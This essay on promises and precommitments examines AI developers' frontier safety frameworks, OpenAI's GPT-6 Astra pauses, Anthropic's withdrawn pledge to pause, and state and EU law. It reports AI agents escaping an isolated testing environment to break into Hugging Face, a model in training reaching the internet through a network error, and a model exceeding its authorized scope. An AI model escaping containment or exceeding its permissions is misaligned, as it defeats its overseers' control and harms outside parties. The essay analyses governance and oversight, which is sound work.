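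Threats differ from promises because an enemy would gladly release a leader from her threat to retaliate. She doesn't wrong him by failing to carry it out, so people who think she must keep her word need to say to whom she owes it. She might owe it to allies who gave up their own weapons because she had promised to defend them. Members of the armed forces might also be bound by their oath to obey orders. Lewis gives such reasons of honour some moral weight, but thinks they become insignificant when the stakes are high enough.

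It is harder to be released from a promise made to many people. If a charity promises 200 donors that it will spend their money on a library, 150 of them can't release it on behalf of the other 50 unless all 200 agreed to be bound by a vote. The charity may also be unable to find some of the donors. Someone who makes a promise to a large group should therefore say at the start who can change the terms, and how.

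A promisor may also have good reason to break a promise if circumstances change. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a strict standard for states. A state may withdraw from a treaty if circumstances change fundamentally in a way the parties didn't foresee, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A state can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking its own obligations. These conditions are sensible for ordinary promises too. If Nadia's van breaks down on Saturday morning, she has an excuse for not lending it, but not if she had ignored a warning light all week.

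Excluding foreseen changes matters especially for precommitments, because their purpose is to settle in advance what to do if something unwelcome happens. Dworkin makes a similar point about threats. Someone may discover that her commitment was a mistake from the start, or her values and beliefs may have changed since. But she can't call it a mistake just because the strategy failed, since she always knew that it might. If a person promises to do something when a trigger arises, the trigger can't count as an unforeseen change that excuses her.

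### Is a public statement of policy a promise?

A public statement is sometimes a promise even if the speaker calls it a policy. On Scanlon's account, much depends on whether the speaker offers an assurance that the audience wants and invites them to rely on it. A shop that advertises refunds on anything returned within 30 days is making a promise, because it wants customers to buy on that basis. If it merely reports that it usually restocks on Thursdays, it is describing its practice, so a customer who finds the shelves empty on Friday may be annoyed, but the shop hasn't broken a promise.

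English law makes a similar distinction for public bodies. In 1993 a health authority moved Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, to a home called Mardon House, and assured her and a few other patients that they could live there for as long as they chose. In 1998 it decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal ruled the following year that breaking this promise was so unfair that it was an abuse of power, because no overriding public interest justified it. The judges distinguished her case from ordinary changes of policy, where an authority sometimes need only take its earlier statement into account and sometimes must first consult the people affected.

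Many statements of policy fall between these two cases. An organization may say how it will respond to a specific event, seek public trust on that basis, and reserve the right to revise the policy. It hasn't then promised to keep the policy forever, but if it has encouraged people to rely on it, it still has Scanlon's duty to prevent their losses. It should explain what has changed and give notice while people can still change their plans. If notice comes too late, it should compensate them or keep to the policy long enough for them to adjust. People must also have been able to understand that the policy could be revised when they decided to rely on it. If an organization advertises a firm commitment and mentions only in the small print that it can drop the commitment at any time, it has still invited people to believe the commitment is firm.

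## What have AI developers committed to in advance, and have they followed through?

Since 2023, many AI developers have published *frontier safety frameworks*, which state how they will respond if one of their models becomes dangerous. These policies fall between a promise and a description of what the developer usually does. Their core is the *if-then commitment*, a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place or delay its work.

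### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and privately encouraged companies to adopt it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, illustrates it with chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, or "tripwire", is a model's ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

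The threshold is hard to test directly, because the ideal experiment would give novices the model and see whether they could make the weapon, which would be far too dangerous. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to do similar work with a harmless substitute or, more easily, ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably well below the threshold, unless the testers failed to get its best performance. A good score is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorized similar questions and the real task is harder. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that developers have to respond when tests show a model getting close to the threshold. This leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers.

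How firmly a commitment binds a developer depends on its escape clause, who can amend it, and who enforces it. Karnofsky suggests that a voluntary commitment could lapse if someone who isn't following similar rules is close to building more capable models. He also expects many current tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two, so developers need some power to amend their frameworks. But that power would also let them rewrite a promise just before it fell due. For enforcement, he proposes outside auditors and eventually regulation, because he doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

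These commitments appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. People who expect a dangerous capability soon get safeguards soon, while people who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than the tests. A commitment can also be worth choosing even if the capability never arrives, because it gives a company a reason to hire security staff and plan safeguards early.

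### The OpenAI Charter and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI made a different kind of conditional promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. According to the Charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The aim was to avoid a race in which nobody had time for safety precautions. However, OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would itself judge whether a rival qualified for help, so outsiders would find it hard to prove that OpenAI was obliged to act.

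At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. Karnofsky's paper reproduces the text. The companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. This is strict, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". A company could therefore keep its word and still take risks that another signatory would consider intolerable.

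### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and called it "a living document". Under that version, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower on a four-level scale, and could deploy it only if that risk was "medium" or lower.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the *High* threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the *Critical* threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model can find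 and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model rated High, and for a model rated Critical it must also have them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what the safeguards for developing Critical models should be, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

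Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. As Karnofsky describes that version, the company would decide case by case which safeguards each level required. If a model approached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other precautions such as more precise early-warning tests. In 2025 the company recommended a level of security for each capability level and added thresholds for harmful manipulation. It also said a response plan might include a pause, which is weaker than promising one.

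| Part | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | High and Critical, in three areas | Critical capability levels, for misuse and for AI that speeds up AI research |
| **Test** | Automated tests with preset scores, then deeper studies if needed | Early-warning tests meant to fire before a model reaches a level |
| **Promised response** | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Safeguards and a safety review before release, with a hold as one possible response |
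| **Escape clause** | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| **Power to amend** | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| **Enforcement within the company** | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides, board committee oversees | Internal governance bodies decide |

OpenAI's promise is firmer on paper because it specifies a halt and when it must happen. But the company also decides whether that condition has been met. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, considers the test scores along with any other evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.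 The post also notes that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical models.

Internal enforcement depends on the people who carry out the assessments. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

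The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also say publicly that it is making the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

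The case for such a clause is that safeguards do less good once a similar system is available without them. In the earlier halting example, halting was worth +16 after the test fired, but −8 if rival laboratories carried on. If there is an even chance that rivals will carry on, an unconditional pledge to halt is worth 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 8 = +4 once the test has fired. A pledge with an accurate escape clause is worth 0.5 × 16 = +8, because the laboratory halts only when halting helps.

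The laboratory might use the clause when it shouldn't. If it falsely claims that rivals are carrying on in a fraction *s* of the cases where they aren't, the pledge is worth 8(1 − *s*), so the clause makes things worse if *s* is above one half. Requiring OpenAI to confirm the facts and announce the change should make false claims rarer. OpenAI's clause is also narrower than the one Karnofsky suggested, which a developer could invoke when a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. OpenAI has to wait until a rival has developed or released a system.

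OpenAI's Charter gives it a reason to stop competing when a careful rival is about to win, whereas the clause in its framework gives it a reason to relax its own safeguards when a rival is careless.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The widest study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers a simpler set of commitments. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangers before release and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer.

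In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score the sixteen companies' public disclosures. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

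A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because the study counts only what companies disclose, and some may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. But people have little reason to trust a promise they can't check, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish evidence that others can verify. The White House commitments also had no trigger. Companies agreed to act straight away, mostly at moderate cost, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a developer would halt valuable work when a danger threshold was reached.

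### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, was a better test because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. The events began in July with an incident that didn't involve Astra. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it repaired its research systems. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause applied to reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for deployment.

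On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, after recent tests, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. Other work continued. OpenAI also began monitoring for dangerous actions whenever Astra was used as an agent, including in training. Eleven days later, many Astra tasks and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold, while smaller training runs went ahead.

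These measures were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. These costs are self-reported but plausible.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It now judged its safeguards good enough for release. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

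OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the designation. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities, with wider access planned for people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Within four weeks of saying that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, OpenAI had confirmed that level and released the model.

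On 20 September, a model in training exploited an error in OpenAI's network setup and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused for a second time, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

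### Which steps did a written rule require?

The April 2025 framework was the main rule in force when OpenAI made these decisions. The middle column of the table below gives the closest duty OpenAI had already written down.

| What OpenAI did | What it had already committed to | What it decided for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack | Review safeguards if there is evidence that they aren't working | To pause, and for how long |
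| Paused Astra work that fell short of new security standards | Extra safeguards during development for models forecast to be Critical | What the standards were and which work could continue |
| Held its largest training run until 28 August | The same extra safeguards | When they were good enough to restart |
| Released Astra with restricted cyber features | Sufficient safeguards before release | To protect the public by limiting who had access |
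| Stopped training and evaluation for 11 days in September | Pause an activity if staff can't quickly dismiss a serious alert | To stop work on all of its most capable models |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Don't release a High or Critical model without sufficient safeguards | Whether the model's test results were good enough |

The September row refers to a monitoring rule that OpenAI announced in August. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule would call for pausing the training run that reached the internet, but not for an 11-day stop across all of OpenAI's most capable models.

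It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. But for Critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to *halt* development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

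OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. It could argue that the halt applies only once a model has reached the threshold, and that it had specified the safeguards by 1 September, when it judged that Astra had done so. It could also argue that it specified them on 7 August, when it announced the stricter controls, and then allowed only work that met them. A critic could reply that Astra didn't become more dangerous on the day OpenAI classified it. If it was already Critical in early August, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had a standard, and a list of new controls in a blog post isn't clearly one. The rule's wording supports both readings, so outsiders can't settle whether OpenAI followed it.

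OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it didn't do so in time. On 18 August, with Astra already under suspicion, it was still planning the revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The update was an expectation rather than a promise, but it mattered because OpenAI was relying on it to supply the missing Critical safeguards. Without them, the company had to decide under pressure how to respond as its models neared the threshold, which a precommitment should prevent.

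OpenAI followed the general direction of its framework and in some respects did more than the framework required. It paused training twice, more by discretion than because of any rule. It doesn't appear to have used its clause about rivals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company said its September pause set it back competitively.

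This evidence is encouraging but limited. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI had strong reasons to secure its systems even without a published framework, because another attack could have harmed it far more than a few weeks of delay. The pause therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if following the framework went against its interests.

### From discretion to rules after September

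OpenAI has started to turn some of these decisions into rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The long-term aim is a *safety case*, a detailed argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

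By 18 November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It also said the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. A ban on internet access is easier to check than a promise of sufficient safeguards, because the training environment either has a connection or doesn't. The reviews leave more room for judgement, and OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

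In another recent case, OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators less access than it had promised. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to have independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will receive access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

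In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead presents them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed later in September, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

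### What the law now requires

Until recently, a developer that departed from its framework faced little more than criticism. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, changed this in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. If they don't, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are complying.

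Under SB 53, a developer may still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law therefore penalizes a developer that breaks a promise still in its framework, but not one that openly withdraws the promise first. The publication requirement gives outsiders a chance to object, although they may not hear of the change until after the developer has acted on it.

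The penalty is also small for something meant to hold a company to its commitments. Even a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than a day. Repeated violations would cost more, and a court finding that a company had broken its own safety rules could seriously damage its reputation. But if a company expected to gain hundreds of millions of dollars by skipping a pause, the fine alone wouldn't stop it.

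New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's law and requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Departing from one's own safety framework is not in itself an offence under the Act. However, developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which commits them to write a framework, carry it out and keep it up to date. OpenAI and Google have signed. A signatory that ignores its framework can no longer rely on the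 code to demonstrate compliance and must show by other means that it has dealt with the risks.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers could make departing from a framework worse for a developer than following it, but only if the departure also breaches a duty under the Act.

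In all three places, much depends on which document counts as the developer's framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian law and the European code. It said the new document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If the promise to halt at the Critical level is among the practices left out, SB 53's duty to comply may not cover it. A company can thus have one framework that is legally enforceable and a more ambitious one that depends mainly on the company keeping its word.

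### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, that the attack was one of 80 known incidents, and that the company obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

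Bonta's suit bears most directly on follow-through in its claim that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

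The court has not yet ruled on these claims. If it accepts the argument about deception, developers could face legal consequences for safety promises that aren't in any statutory framework, and these could cost far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. That would make existing promises more expensive to break, but it would also give developers a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones, because a company that has promised little is unlikely to mislead anyone about whether it keeps its promises.

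## Was Anthropic's pledge to pause unwise to choose, unwise to follow, or neither?

OpenAI did not withdraw its promise to halt, and then had to decide what the promise required. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar promise in September 2023 to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before ever having to stop. Some arguments about the withdrawal concern whether pausing would have done any good, and others concern whether Anthropic should have made the pledge in the first place.

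### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around *AI Safety Levels*, loosely modelled on the levels that the US government uses for handling dangerous germs. Each level matches a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they require. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at the second level. A third-level model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself without help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security that would make the model's weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. It could deploy the model only if experts tried to get significant help from it with catastrophic misuse and failed.

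Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy, which it said it was adopting unilaterally.

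The trigger was a set of tests, which Anthropic would run each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. It designed them to fire early, leaving a buffer of roughly sixfold growth before the danger point. If a test fired and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test turned out to be overcautious, it could resume after writing better tests and updating the policy. Otherwise it had to wait until the safeguards were ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

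Anthropic could get out of the pledge in two ways. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, as long as Anthropic published the change before it took effect. The company could also loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition didn't count as an emergency. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it would encourage a "race to the bottom".

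Anthropic widened the exception a year later, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organization GovAI. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

| Version | Change to the pledge |
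|---|---|
| **1.0** (September 2023) | Pause if safeguards aren't ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| **2.0** (October 2024) | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| **2.1** (March 2025) | Clarifies which capabilities need more than third-level safeguards |
| **2.2** (May 2025) | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| **3.0** (February 2026) | Removes the pledge to pause |

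In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level, including the tests that would give warning of it, before training a third-level model, but this promise was later dropped. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had just released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level safeguards, without publishing those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

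### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The company dropped this language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn.

Anthropic now separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it will do by itself, which is fairly modest. For example, it will keep its third-level safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. At higher levels, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model. This is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

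The company also added two kinds of document (Anthropic, 2026). A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress towards them but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses how dangerous its models are and explains why it went ahead with them. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

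Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes a limited promise to delay. The company must delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

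### Would pausing alone have done any good?

Kaplan defended the change by telling TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic likewise argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events.

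This argument is about the value of following the pledge. In the earlier example, halting was worth +16 if it averted the danger and −8 if rivals carried on. On those figures, a laboratory should halt unless it thinks rivals are more than two-thirds likely to carry on. Kaplan evidently thinks the chance is much higher than that, and he is probably right for a pause lasting years.

However, a pause can also prevent harm from the company's own model. If thieves would have stolen the model's weights, pausing in time prevents the theft whatever rivals do. Kaplan answers that Anthropic wouldn't be adding any risk if others were going ahead anyway. That is true only if rivals' models are as capable as Anthropic's and as poorly protected. If Anthropic is ahead, it creates the danger first, and Mowshowitz complains that the new policy lets it do so. The surviving promise to delay addresses this problem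 only for models that could automate AI research, and only when Anthropic's lead is large and obvious.

The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it. Any developer can say this about itself, and if saying it were enough to justify continuing, no developer would ever pause.

Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted governments or rivals to act. But Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 after joining Anthropic, thinks that when the company first had to pause, the evidence would be too weak to persuade anyone. He expects Anthropic would then look alarmist and lose investors and staff to its rivals. He adds that a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is winning.

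Anthropic's experience supports his point about the evidence. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial left the question open. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Ambiguous evidence can also be a reason to have a fixed threshold, though. Chris Painter of METR worries that if there isn't one, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

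Rivals' behaviour was a weak reason for removing the pledge, because the 2024 exception already let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a careless competitor passed a threshold or was about to. The pledge therefore bound Anthropic mainly when rivals were far behind or equally careful, which is when a pause does the most good. Anthropic also says in version 3.4 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones carry on, hasn't yet arisen. Anyone who defends dropping the pledge altogether has to show that merely having it did harm.

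### Did the thresholds discourage honest assessment?

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's pledge to pause put pressure on the people assessing its models. If the company had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed safeguards that nobody knew how to build, or else a pause that might last for years. The assessors knew this. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

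This is an adoption effect, like staff avoiding the safety test in the halting example. It could make the pledge unwise to choose even if every pause it required would be worthwhile.

Whether it does depends on what would happen without the pledge. Suppose a company with a pledge admits only 40% of the time that a dangerous model has reached the threshold, and always pauses when it admits this. Without the pledge, it admits the danger 90% of the time but pauses in only 30% of those cases.

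| | Admits the danger | Pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **With the pledge** | 40% | 40% |
| **Without the pledge** | 90% | 0.9 × 30% = 27% |

Dropping the pledge leads to fewer pauses and more warnings. Karnofsky expects little from one company pausing alone, so he should prefer the warnings. But he also expects ambiguous evidence to persuade few people, which makes the warnings less valuable too.

Anthropic behaved better at the third level than his argument might suggest. In February 2025, its safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, rivals were rushing to release their own models and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held the model back for almost a week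 of tests, which found it less capable than the team had feared. Three months later, the company applied third-level safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although it wasn't certain the model needed them.

But Anthropic says it could put the third level's safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and that this might not be true of higher levels. The research institute RAND describes its strictest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible". The pressure Karnofsky describes would have grown as the models improved.

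Pressure may already have affected the rules. In the month it activated the third level, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that level's security standard covered. According to Anthropic's version history, the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now excluded all sophisticated insiders. A company under pressure can change what a threshold requires as well as deny that a model has reached it. Mowshowitz counts such changes among the old policy's failures.

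Anthropic could have reduced the pressure and kept the pledge by letting outsiders decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic says no well-established organizations do this kind of review. The new policy requires outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise Anthropic assesses itself, and it still has a reason to understate its risks, since customers and regulators can read the reports. It can also justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risks from other companies' models. The board and the Trust must approve the report if this argument plays a major part in the decision, but both belong to the company.

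Karnofsky also thinks unattainable goals misdirect effort. He says work towards third-level protection against jailbreaks was urgent and focused because the target was difficult but achievable, while planning for the fourth level felt abstract and hopeless. This is a good reason to set achievable goals, but Anthropic could have set them without withdrawing its pledge to pause.

### What people had relied on

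Mowshowitz argues that people made important decisions because of the pledge and that Anthropic benefited. Much of his evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. When one critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, adds that the pledge helped Anthropic recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation.

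People at Anthropic accept some of this. Drake Thomas, an employee, agrees that staff, including himself, made the pledge sound more ironclad than it was. Hubinger says he was only explaining what the policy's limits were and didn't claim they would never change. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

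Anthropic owed timely warning of any change to the people who had relied on the pledge. It announced the change before it had to break the pledge, and Mowshowitz thanks it for that. But according to Thomas, Anthropic's staff were discussing something like the new policy by January 2025, and the public learned of the change only when it took effect in February 2026. For those thirteen months, people deciding whether to work there, or how strictly to regulate AI companies, had reason to think the pledge was settled. Anthropic could have told them it was under review.

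Hardly any of the critics conclude that Anthropic should have kept the pledge. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable, thinks the company should never have published it, and agrees with abandoning it. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but not because of the policy, since Anthropic would then seem to be holding others back only because it had trapped itself. Mowshowitz says almost nobody wants a senseless pause just because Anthropic promised one. Both want the company to be accountable for breaking its word. Their argument is mainly against having made the pledge in that form.

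They also think that withdrawing the pledge weakens Anthropic's future promises. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls Anthropic employees reassuring him in 2022 that the company wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, the employees pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Habryka objects to employees saying that the company is "committed" to its new policy, and Mowshowitz suggests saying "intending" instead.

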